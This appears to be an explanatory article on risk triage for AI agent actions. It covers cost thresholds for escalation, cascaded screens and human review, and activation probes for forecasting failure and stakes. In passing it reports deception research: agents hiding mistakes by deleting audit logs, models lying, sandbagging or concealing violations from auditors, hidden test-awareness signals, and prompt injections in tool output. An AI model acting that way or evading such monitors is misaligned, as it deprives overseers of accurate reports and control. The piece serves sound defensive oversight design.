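# Risk triage of AI actions: deciding which ones get stronger review

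## When is a stronger check worth its cost?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, changing files and using other software. It can take far more actions than people or expensive models can check. Risk triage means giving all or most actions a cheap first check, called a screen, and sending only some of them on to a stronger one.

Suppose an agent is about to run a command. The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent, can let the command run, or can escalate it: send it on to a stronger check, such as a larger model or a person, which costs more than the cheap screen that looks at everything. Four numbers decide whether escalation pays. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, e the chance that the stronger check prevents that loss, and c the price of the check. Letting the action run costs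 p × L on average. Escalating it costs c for certain, plus p × (1 − e) × L for the harm that the check fails to stop. Subtract one from the other and the rule drops out: escalate when

p × e × L > c

or, put differently, when p is above c / (e × L). Take a $5 human review that stops 80% of harmful actions, and a loss of $10,000. The break-even probability is 5 / 8,000, or 1 in 1,600. An action that is 99.9% likely to be harmless should still go to the reviewer.

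People tend to leave out the term e. A reviewer who approves everything has an e of zero and isn't worth using, however dangerous the actions are. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the rule for the case where the human is always right: a model should escalate when its probability of being correct is below 1 minus the ratio of escalation cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. They also prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence raises expected cost, because it shifts the effective threshold by the same amount.

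With a threshold of 75%, overconfidence of 0.1 percentage points makes little difference. With a $5 review and a $10,000 loss, the threshold is 99.95%, and the same overconfidence makes the model escalate only when the chance of harm passes 0.15%, three times the correct level. So the larger the loss, the more the rule depends on accurate estimates of probabilities very close to zero, which are the hardest to check against experience.

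### Chow's reject option

The rule predates AI agents by about seventy years. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a machine for reading printed characters, some of them smudged or badly printed. The machine could decline to read a character, and Chow designed it to minimise expected risk, given a weight assigned in advance to each consequence. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimum rejection rule and shows that the error rate follows directly from the reject function, which measures how many cases the system rejects at each threshold.

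Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the modern form of the rule, which is to predict the label with the lowest expected loss and abstain when even that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. In the notation above, the rule is to abstain when p × L > c. The formula has no e because Chow's model gives every rejected case a fixed cost and assumes that the clerk then reads the smudged character correctly. That assumption was fair for a clerk reading paper, but it is a poor one for a tired engineer reviewing a long shell command.

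Chow's rule also needs the true probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that a single threshold does not give the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. The counterpart for an agent would be a separate threshold for each kind of action, such as file deletions or outgoing email, tuned to how inaccurate the score is for that kind.

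### What a fixed budget changes

Most operators have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a price per review. Chow's 1957 paper covered this case with an alternative criterion, which is to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this as the natural model when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining but the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected cases.

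The two problems have the same kind of answer. Franc and colleagues prove that a threshold on expected loss is optimal whether the designer fixes a penalty for abstaining, the share of cases the system must handle itself, or the error rate allowed on those cases. (For cases exactly at the threshold, the system may need to choose at random to hit the target exactly.) *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about pairs of models. Under mild conditions, for any cap on how often the second model runs, some penalty per call yields the same policy.

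Under a fixed budget, the cost of reviewing another case is therefore the expected benefit of the case it displaces, which is usually much higher than the reviewer's wage. If the last case to fit into the day has an expected benefit of $300, adding another review costs $300 because that case has to be dropped.

*A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that ranking cases by expected benefit is optimal for fraud teams whose capacity varies from day to day. The case with the highest expected benefit goes to the review slot most likely to be available, the second highest to the next most likely slot, and so on. Swapping any two cases would move the one with the larger expected benefit to a less certain slot, so no swap can raise the total expected benefit.

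Actions are best ranked for review by p × e × L. Ranking by p alone gives the same order only when e and L are constant, which they rarely are. For bank transfers, *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) assigns a fixed cost to investigating any transfer and a cost equal to the full amount of the transfer to missing a fraud. If an investigation costs $5, a $100 transfer is worth investigating once the chance of fraud reaches 5%, and a $10,000 transfer once it reaches 0.05%. When review costs also differ, it makes sense to rank by benefit per dollar of review.

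The chance e varies as well. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the optimal rule for two models is to call the second when its probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. The first model's confidence is enough to decide this if the second is equally reliable on all inputs. But on inputs where the labels are pure noise, the first model is unsure and the second does no better, so every call is wasted. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) also derives a threshold on the same kind of quantity. It minimises how often an agent seeks help, subject to a cap on the share of cases where help would have mattered and the agent went without it. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) calls the per-case gain the delegation value, which can be negative.

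A budget and a price are equivalent over the whole stream of cases, but not within each hour. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compares a policy that alerts on a top share of recent scores with one that uses the fraud probability. With half the usual analysts, the share-based policy let through 39.9% of losses, against 31.4% for the probability-based policy. It sent its quota in both quiet and busy hours, and more of its alerts expired. The share-based policy did better only when the scorer had become so saturated that its probabilities were useless and only its ranking of cases could still be used.

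### What the Neyman–Pearson lemma adds

If all harmful actions do equal harm and the stronger check works equally well on all of them, only p matters for the order. The remaining problem is which score to rank by. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved this for two fully specified hypotheses, which here are that an action is harmless and that it is dangerous. Among all rules with a given false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that a rule flags), the one that catches the most dangerous actions flags every action with a high enough likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the action is dangerous, divided by its probability if the action is harmless.

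This is again a swapping argument. If another rule has the same false alarm rate as the likelihood-ratio rule, the cases that only it flags produce as many false alarms as the cases that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags. But its cases all have ratios below the cutoff, while the likelihood-ratio rule's cases are all at or above it, so the other rule catches no more bad actions and normally fewer.

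By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an action is dangerous equal the odds from the base rate (the share of all actions that are dangerous) times the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the same for every action, so ranking by p gives the same order as ranking by the likelihood ratio. A team can therefore build a good ranking from a test set in which half the actions are dangerous, even though the share is much lower in real traffic. But the cutoff depends on the base rate, so it can't come from that test set. If 20 in 100,000 actions are dangerous, the $5 review of an action that could cause a $10,000 loss is worthwhile once the evidence is about 3 times as likely to appear with a dangerous action as with a harmless one. If 2 in 100,000 are dangerous, the evidence must be about 31 times as likely.

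Neyman and Pearson wrote that how to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm "must be left to the investigator". They compared it to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine. In triage, L represents that judgement. When L differs between actions, ranking them by likelihood ratio alone no longer gives the right order.

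### The arithmetic of a cascade

Operators usually build a cascade rather than choose between one screen and one reviewer. In a cascade, each check takes more resources than the last, and only flagged cases move on. The standard arithmetic comes from *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* by Viola and Jones, whose detector had to search every small window of a photograph for a face, when nearly all windows contain none. The first of its 38 stages used two features of the image to reject about half of the empty windows while keeping close to 100% of the faces.

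The false alarm rate of such a chain is the product of the stages' false alarm rates, and its detection rate is the product of their detection rates. If each of ten stages passes 30% of non-faces and 99% of faces, the whole chain passes about 6 in a million non-faces and about 90% of faces. Adding stages therefore cuts false alarms much faster than it adds misses, which is why early stages should flag generously. The average effort per case is the effort of the first check, plus the effort of each later check times the share of cases that reach it. In a small experiment, ten stages of 20 features each ran nearly ten times faster than a single classifier with 200 features, with about the same accuracy.

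Here is the same arithmetic for an AI agent, with invented but plausible numbers. The agent makes 100,000 tool calls a day, each one a request to run a command, change a file or use some other tool. Twenty are dangerous, and each of those costs $10,000 if it goes through.

The screen costs $0.0005 a call, or $50 a day for 100,000 calls. It flags 19 of the 20 dangerous calls (95%) and 7,998 of the 99,980 harmless ones (8%). A model then checks those 8,017 calls at $0.05 each, for $401. On average, it flags 17.1 of the 19 dangerous calls (90%) and 400 of the harmless ones (5%). A person reviews those 417 calls at $5 each, for $2,085, and stops 80% of the dangerous ones.

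The whole chain costs $2,536 and stops 13.7 dangerous calls out of 20. No single stage misses more than a fifth of what reaches it, yet together they miss almost a third. The alternatives compare as follows, per day:

| Arrangement | Cost of checks | Dangerous calls stopped | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Screen, model, human | $2,536 | 13.7 | $63,200 | $65,736 |
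| Model on every call, then human | $30,085 | 14.4 | $56,000 | $86,085 |
| Screen, then human | $40,137 | 15.2 | $48,000 | $88,137 |
| Human on every call | $500,000 | 16 | $40,000 | $540,000 |

Reviewing everything by hand stops the most dangerous calls but is far worse than doing nothing, because it costs $31,250 for each $10,000 loss it prevents.

The table also shows that applying the escalation rule one stage at a time can mislead, because a stronger check has to be compared with the best cheaper arrangement, which is not always letting the calls run. After the screen has flagged a call, the chance of danger is about 1 in 420, well above the 1 in 1,600 that justifies a human review. Sending every flagged call straight to a person is therefore better than letting them all run, but it is worse than putting the model check in between. Skipping the model check stops 1.5 more dangerous calls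 but costs an extra $37,600, or nearly $25,000 for each one.

Of the 417 calls that reach a person, 17 are dangerous, about 4%. Axelsson made a similar calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a computer network with 100,000 events and 2 intrusions a day. A detector that caught every intrusion but falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events would still be wrong in a third of its alarms. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about them by then. The cost rule still strongly favors review at 4%, because each review is worth about $328 and costs $5. But the rule takes e as fixed, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop looking properly. If the only alternative is to let the calls run, e could fall to just over 1% in this example before the reviews cost more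 than they saved. The operator would lose most of the protection it expected well before e fell that far.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the correct overall rate only if each rate is measured on the cases that reach that stage, which is how Viola and Jones define them. A team that tests each check separately on ordinary traffic and multiplies the results is assuming that the checks err independently, which they usually don't. If a small model wrongly flags a harmless command, a large one often will too. Viola and Jones also found that later stages had higher false alarm rates at a given detection rate, because earlier stages had already removed the easy cases. To address this, they trained each stage on the false alarms of the stages before it.

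Review costs more when the model check repeats the screen's mistakes. Suppose the model check falsely flags 5% of ordinary harmless calls but 25% of the harmless calls that the screen wrongly flagged. Then about 2,000 harmless calls reach a person instead of 400, and the daily bill rises from $2,536 to roughly $10,500.

For misses, the effect is the opposite. Suppose the screen alone would catch 19 of the 20 dangerous calls and the model alone would catch 18. If they err independently, both will flag 17.1 of the calls on average. If the screen's one miss is also among the model's two, both will flag 18. A cascade catches a dangerous call only if every stage flags it, so it catches more when the stages miss the same calls.

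The result reverses when both checks review every call and either can stop it. The combined miss rate (the share of dangerous calls that get through) then falls to 0.5% if their misses are independent, but stays at 5% if their misses fully overlap. An operator can use this design to guard against a screen's blind spots, but it helps only to the extent that the two checks miss different calls. A cascade doesn't provide this protection because no later stage reviews the calls that the screen passes.

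### Where the answer flips

The best arrangement depends on the loss per dangerous call. With 20 dangerous calls a day, the three-stage cascade starts to save more than it costs when the loss is about $185 per call. Above roughly $25,000, it is better to drop the model check and send everything the screen flags to a person. Having a person review every call is best only above about $575,000. Running the model on every call before a person looks is never the cheapest of the five arrangements.

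Changing the base rate has much the same effect as changing the loss. If the loss stays at $10,000 per dangerous call, the cascade breaks even at about one dangerous call every three days. Direct human review of flagged calls becomes the better choice at around 50 a day, and review of everything at around 1,140. At that point more than 1% of all calls are dangerous, and the operator should probably switch the agent off. To a good approximation, the choice depends on the product of the two numbers, which is the expected loss per day with no checks. An operator who is unsure of both can often still tell which range the product falls in, because the ranges are wide. In the example at $10,000 a call, being wrong by a factor of two doesn't change which check is best.

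### Delay and blocked work

So far a harmless call has cost nothing beyond the review itself. Really it waits, and sometimes the reviewer wrongly stops it. If w is the cost of the delay, b the chance that the stronger check blocks a harmless action and h the cost of such a block, the rule becomes: escalate when

p × e × L > c + w + (1 − p) × b × h

A delay worth $20 adds about $8,300 a day to the three-stage cascade and $2 million to reviewing everything. The cascade survives this easily.

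Blocking matters more, because it decides whether the human stage should exist. If the operator removed the reviewers and blocked every call the model check flags, it would stop 17.1 dangerous calls instead of 13.7, since no reviewer would let flagged calls through, and the checks would cost only $451. But it would also block 400 harmless calls a day, and the human stage in this example is there to rescue such calls. Even compared with reviewers who never block harmless work, automatic blocking is better unless a wrong block costs more than about $91. A block may cost cents if the agent can try another way, or thousands of dollars if the agent is in the middle of restoring a customer's database.

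Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) address the same problem in Amazon's fraud system. In *FraudFox*, they derive a rule for choosing which orders to investigate, using a simplified version of the system. The rule accounts for the fraud probability, the price of the order, the investigation cost, the profit margin and the friction, meaning the goodwill lost when the company investigates an honest customer. Under this rule, the tolerated fraud probability falls along a hyperbola as the price rises. They reject the more obvious rule of multiplying the fraud probability by the price and investigating when the result is large, because Amazon would then investigate almost every expensive order and make legitimate customers with large orders wait.

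With a 10% margin, a loss of 90% of the price on a missed fraud, a $5 investigation and $20 of friction (the dollar figures are illustrative), the rule lets a $50 order through without investigation if the probability of fraud is below 43%. The threshold drops to 14% for a $500 order and 10.5% for a $5,000 order, but it never falls below 10%, because the profit on an honest sale also grows with the price. Simply multiplying the probability of fraud by the loss, with the cutoff set to match the rule at $500, would mean investigating the $5,000 order at 1.4%. A similar problem arises with AI agents. A mistaken change to a production system is dangerous, but delaying the change is also expensive, so a rule based only on the danger will stop the most valuable work first.

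### Losses too large to average

This approach minimises the average cost, which is reasonable when losses are small and frequent enough to even out. Suppose that once in 1,000 days the agent makes a call that costs $1 billion, for an average loss of $1 million a day. The cheapest arrangement is then to send everything the screen flags straight to a person, which removes 76% of the loss for about $40,000 a day. Reviewing every call by hand would remove 80%, but the extra four points would save $40,000 a day and cost about $460,000 a day. Reviewing only the flagged calls still leaves an 8% chance each year of losing $1 billion, which would bankrupt a company worth $500 million.

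Reviewing everything would still leave a 7% yearly chance of the event. A cap on that probability is a better target here than expected cost, and it can be met by choosing what to review by the kind of action instead of the score. If only 50 calls a day can do such damage, such as those that can delete backups, having two people review each one costs $500 a day. This lowers the yearly chance to about 1.4% if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, though they are not very independent when both people have the same training and look at the same screen.

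The once-in-1,000-days figure is also a guess. An operator could go a year without a case and still not know whether the true rate is once in 1,000 days or once in 300. When L is a billion dollars, the difference between those rates outweighs every other number in the calculation. Keeping deleted backups recoverable for a month would reduce L without requiring an estimate of p.

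## What can be predicted before the model writes anything?

The cost rule needs a value of p for every action, and estimating p takes the least compute before the model has written anything. The operator already has the request, the standing instructions, the list of tools the model may use, and the internal numbers the model computed while reading them. With a forecast based on these, the operator can send the request to a stronger model or a person without running a first attempt. An agent reaches this point many times in one job because it reads new input after every tool call.

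### Rules and word counts

A triage signal is a score or rule that estimates, at little cost, how much an action needs a stronger check. The simplest is a rule based on the type of tool or request, such as sending payments to a person for review and letting web searches run. Such a rule takes almost no resources, and an operator can write it before collecting any data, but it is hard to choose which features of a request the rule should use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open models on harmful requests that each included a web address, gave them a tool for fetching the page, and varied the wording. Neutralising the requested operation ("explain how to produce") changed how often the models called the tool by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for neutralising the harmful topic. A rule based on what the user wants done should therefore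 predict tool calls better than a list of banned subjects, though the operation's effect was 40 points in one model and slightly reversed in another.

A rule on tools also misses harm that needs no tool. In the same study, Mistral-7B called the tool on 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models tested. When it didn't call the tool, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

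The next simplest method is to count words. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would solve a problem from the question's length, and from TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and its rarity elsewhere. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random solved problem above a random unsolved one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On mathematics, length scored between 0.46 and 0.73 depending on the model, and TF-IDF between 0.58 and 0.72. On coding problems, TF-IDF reached 0.83 for one model, slightly better than the 0.81 from a probe of the model's internal state. A more complex signal is worth installing only if it beats this baseline.

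Word counts can also predict well because of quirks in how a benchmark's prompts are worded. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that in one of their benchmarks, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the behaviour they were studying with an AUROC of 0.973. There is no reason to expect that result to carry over to real traffic.

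### Outside predictors and the model's own forecast

An operator can train a classifier to predict, from the text of a question, whether a model will answer it correctly. The training data comes from running the model on thousands of questions and recording which ones it gets right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built such classifiers, known as assessors, on top of a commercial model that turns each question into 3,072 numbers. An assessor doesn't need access to the internals of the model it is predicting, so it works even for a model that the operator rents.

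An operator can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its chances, but most ranked the tasks better than random guessing would. Newer or larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although Claude models improved from one version to the next. For these single-step tasks, the team had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could solve the whole task in private before giving its estimate. To get a forecast from a reasoning model before it starts work, an operator would therefore have to turn off the process that will decide the outcome.

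Barkan and colleagues then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too much work. This is the shifted threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe. After a few failures in the same conversation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. An operator can make the same correction from outside by comparing a model's stated chances of success with its results, but this only corrects the average estimate and doesn't improve the model's poor ranking of tasks.

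Models' forecasts are poor at ranking longer jobs by their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents forecast success on 100 difficult software tasks after reading the code repository but without running anything. AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and with so few tasks none of these is clearly better than guessing. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%. Stronger models have come out since, and their results may differ. It may help to ask models instead how much effort a task needs and how able they are to do it. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that these ratings predict correctness better than stated confidence does, especially on harder tasks.

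### How an activation probe works

As a model reads, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Llama-3.3-70B each list has 8,192 entries. These numbers are the model's activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. For forecasting, the natural place to read is at the last few tokens of the prompt, where the model has taken in the whole request and is about to write. The standard probe is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

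score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer and one token, w₁ to w_d are weights learned from examples, and b is a constant that some designs leave out. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a sum of −4 gives 0.018. The model computes the activations anyway, so scoring adds one multiplication and one addition per activation.

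For a success probe, the labels come from the model's own results. The team feeds in a question, stores the activations at the end of the prompt, lets the model answer, and labels the answer 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Because models usually sample their answers with some randomness, one attempt gives a noisy label. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran each question 5 times on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 50 times on smaller models. They used either the share of right answers or whether the most common answer was right as the label. They then adjusted the yes-or-no probes' scores on held-out questions to match observed success rates. The probe is therefore specific to one model at one setting, and a new version of the model requires new labels.

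Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe. They averaged the model's activations over the questions it got right and subtracted the average over the questions it got wrong, which gave a vector w. A new question with activations h gets the score (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far h lies from the midpoint toward the average for correct answers. It ranks questions but isn't a probability, so it can be used to fill a fixed number of review slots but not to apply the cost rule.

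### Where a correctness probe transfers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained this probe on trivia questions for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC of the probe, the best assessor, and the models' stated confidence, averaged over the six models. The assessor was trained on the same trivia questions, while stated confidence needs no training.

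| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on trivia but lost most of its skill on other questions, presumably because it had learned which trivia topics are hard. The probe held up much better on other facts. It also needed little data. It gave decent results with 160 questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of about 48,000. There were some exceptions to the average results. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence scored 0.91 on simple sums, while its probe scored 0.84.

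Every method performed close to chance on word problems. The paper takes this as a sign that the model represents factual and arithmetic correctness differently, but the probe did well on simple sums, so arithmetic alone can't explain the failure. Word problems take several steps, and a probe trained on one-step recall has had no examples of multi-step failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues show that a probe trained on mathematics can predict whether a model will solve mathematics problems. A probe trained on customers' factual questions may therefore be useless on shell commands, and the operator won't know until someone tests it on them.

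These scores may also slightly overstate the probe's performance. The team counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those answers had the lowest probe scores. The probe is therefore partly predicting that the model will decline to answer, which the operator would have seen anyway.

### Why more reasoning makes the forecast worse

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on competition and school mathematics and on coding problems. Their linear probes mostly beat both text baselines on mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85. The lowest figure came from GPT-OSS-20B, which has a setting for how long it reasons before it answers. In this table the target is whether the most common of five answers is right:

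| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned longer, it solved more problems, but its failures became harder to predict. This is probably because the probe reads the model's state before the reasoning starts. If the model reasons only briefly, much of what determines the answer is already set at that point, such as whether it has learned a method for this kind of problem. During longer reasoning, it may try one approach, find an error and start again, so the outcome depends on steps that don't exist when the probe runs. Longer reasoning also solves many of the problems that were easy to predict as failures, and the few remaining failures are on problems that looked solvable.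 The coding results fit this explanation, since more effort raised success only from 77% to 79% and lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.69.

Lugoloobi and colleagues offer another explanation. As the model's reasoning effort increases, the length of its reasoning increasingly tracks how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. Human difficulty also stays easy to read from the activations at every effort setting, while the model's success rate becomes harder to read. This may well be part of the explanation, but the model writes its reasoning after the probe has run, so the length of that reasoning describes the gap more than it explains it.

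The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, recovered to 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that the information was still there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. But this recovery may not be real. The figure is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model missed just two of those at high effort. The nonlinear probe also showed no recovery on a separate set of 2,975 competition problems, where the task was to predict the share of right answers. There, the rank correlation between forecast and result fell from 0.44 to 0.11 for the nonlinear probe and from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear one, so the decline at high effort looks real.

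A mediocre forecast can still save money when mistakes do little harm. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Their router had five options: two small models, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. It scored each option as its predicted chance of success minus a weight times its cost, then chose the highest score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On the harder AIME 2025, it saved about a third. On GSM8K, the router settled on a small specialist model that was as accurate as the expensive one at a seventh of the price. An operator could get that saving by comparing the models' averages and switching. The main cost figures count only what the models write, so they leave out the cost of having each probe's own model read the question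 first.

### Forecasting stakes

A probe can also estimate how much a mistake would matter. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. There were no outcomes to use as labels, so GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the team discarded the middle scores and any ratings GPT-4o marked as low-confidence. The probes were trained on about 8,000 synthetic texts and tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and social media posts about mental health. The best probes weighed every token in the conversation, while a version that used only the last token did consistently badly.

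The probe's mean AUROC was about 0.92 on the unseen datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data. The same Llama model scored 0.93 when prompted to judge the stakes directly. The probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while a separate 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, a million times more. This saving in compute assumes that the large model is running anyway and that the operator can read its activations, which someone who rents a model through an interface usually can't.

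At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither catches enough to be the only check. As the first stage of a cascade, the probe can flag far more cases and so catch far more of the high-stakes ones. Real traffic would probably be harder than these tests, because the team removed borderline cases and made half of each test set high-stakes.

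Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was uneven. On most datasets the probes underestimated the share of high-stakes cases, and they did worst on mental health posts and doctor–patient conversations. An operator who put these scores straight into the cost rule would review too little. Most of the language-model monitors were also poorly calibrated, so both kinds of score need correcting with labelled examples from local traffic. Just 32 local examples also improved the ranking.

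The probe missed some high-stakes cases because the stakes depended on facts outside the conversation. A request for a stock price is trivial in a chat but serious when the agent works for a trading company, and the text may look the same in both. A rule based on what the agent can access would handle that case better than any probe of the text. The probe also raised false alarms over surface wording, such as flagging a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". A yes-or-no label for high stakes doesn't distinguish a loss of $10,000 from one of $1 billion.

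### Why this is not a forecast of misconduct

A success probe estimates the chance that the model gets a task wrong. A stakes probe estimates something close to L, the size of the loss. Misconduct is a separate event, in which the model does something nobody authorised, often competently. For example, an agent might delete an audit log to hide an earlier mistake. The deletion is easy, so a success probe would predict a low chance of failure.

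Stakes also don't reliably predict deception. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B on several datasets. Deception rose with the stakes on two kinds of test, where the model lied or deliberately underperformed, and had no clear relation to the stakes on two others. On a fifth, where the model could conceal a possible rule violation from an auditor, deception fell as the stakes rose. Reviewing only the highest-stakes cases on that test would probably have caught fewer lies than picking cases at random.

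Forecasting misconduct requires labelled examples of misconduct, or at least of a state that comes before it. Donnelly and colleagues built a case where the label is known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer when it thought a prompt was a test, while keeping this out of its written reasoning. Recognising a test isn't misconduct, but an operator would want to know if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. The team applied probes from the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The best of ten probes, read just before the reasoning began, had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four benchmarks. The best of 22 readouts from another method, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72. On one benchmark, neither was distinguishable from guessing.

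*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on harmful actions. The team gave five open models matched requests, with and without tools for finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call once tools were available, so refusals in chat are a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent. The team also looked for an internal signal, using the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless chat requests as a direction. Unsafe calls were more likely when a prompt's activations, measured just before the model responded, lay less far in that direction. This measure predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86 across the five models.

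That signal is real and present before the first word, but it may be a better predictor of whether the model will act than of whether the action will be safe. When these models did call a tool after a harmful request, 73% to 100% of the calls were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call was nearly the same as predicting any call. When the team artificially restored the signal to its chat level, most of the drop in unsafe calls came from the model no longer calling tools. The experiment covered single calls that were never executed, and the harmful intent came from the user, so it didn't test an agent that goes wrong on a harmless job.

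An AUROC of that size is also too low for the screen in the earlier cascade, which caught 95% of dangerous calls while flagging 8% of harmless ones. If the scores of dangerous and harmless calls follow bell curves of equal width, that screen needs an AUROC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a screen with an AUROC of 0.86 would catch about 55% of dangerous calls if it flagged 8% of harmless ones, and a screen at 0.76 would catch about a third. The screen at 0.86 would have to flag more than half of all harmless calls to catch 95% of dangerous ones.

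Better labels and probes trained on actual unsafe calls could raise these figures. The choice of label matters. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studies agents that meet a prompt injection, an attacker's instruction hidden in material they read. It counts an agent as complying if it makes a state-changing call containing, for example, the attacker's bank account number. The benchmark's official check requires the attacker's goal to succeed in full, so a transfer to the attacker with the wrong subject line counts as safe. A probe trained on the official label would learn to classify such transfers as safe.

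Injections also limit what can be forecast from the opening request. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a readout of internal states separated tool calls that followed an injected instruction from other calls, scoring 0.995 and 0.93 out of 1 in two models on attack goals left out of the readout's training. But the injected instructions were in tool output, so there was nothing to detect until the agent had called a tool.

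## What does watching the model work add?

Once the model has started, an operator can also look at the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, its activations as it reasons, a second model's score for each step, and the tool calls it proposes.

The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. Reasoning changes nothing outside the model, so stopping it midway wastes only compute. Once an answer has streamed to the screen, the user may have read it, so the streaming classifiers in some products have to check the text as it appears. The software around an agent receives each tool call as text and can hold it before anything runs, but it can't undo earlier calls.

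| Signal | Extra cost | When it arrives | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | With each token | The user has read part of a streamed answer |
| Activation probe | Very little, but needs access to the model's internals | With each token or sentence | The same |
| Step score | A second model reads every step | After each step | The step's own tool call has run, if the scorer waits for its result |
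| Proposed action | From one rule lookup to several model calls | Before each tool call runs | Earlier calls have taken effect |

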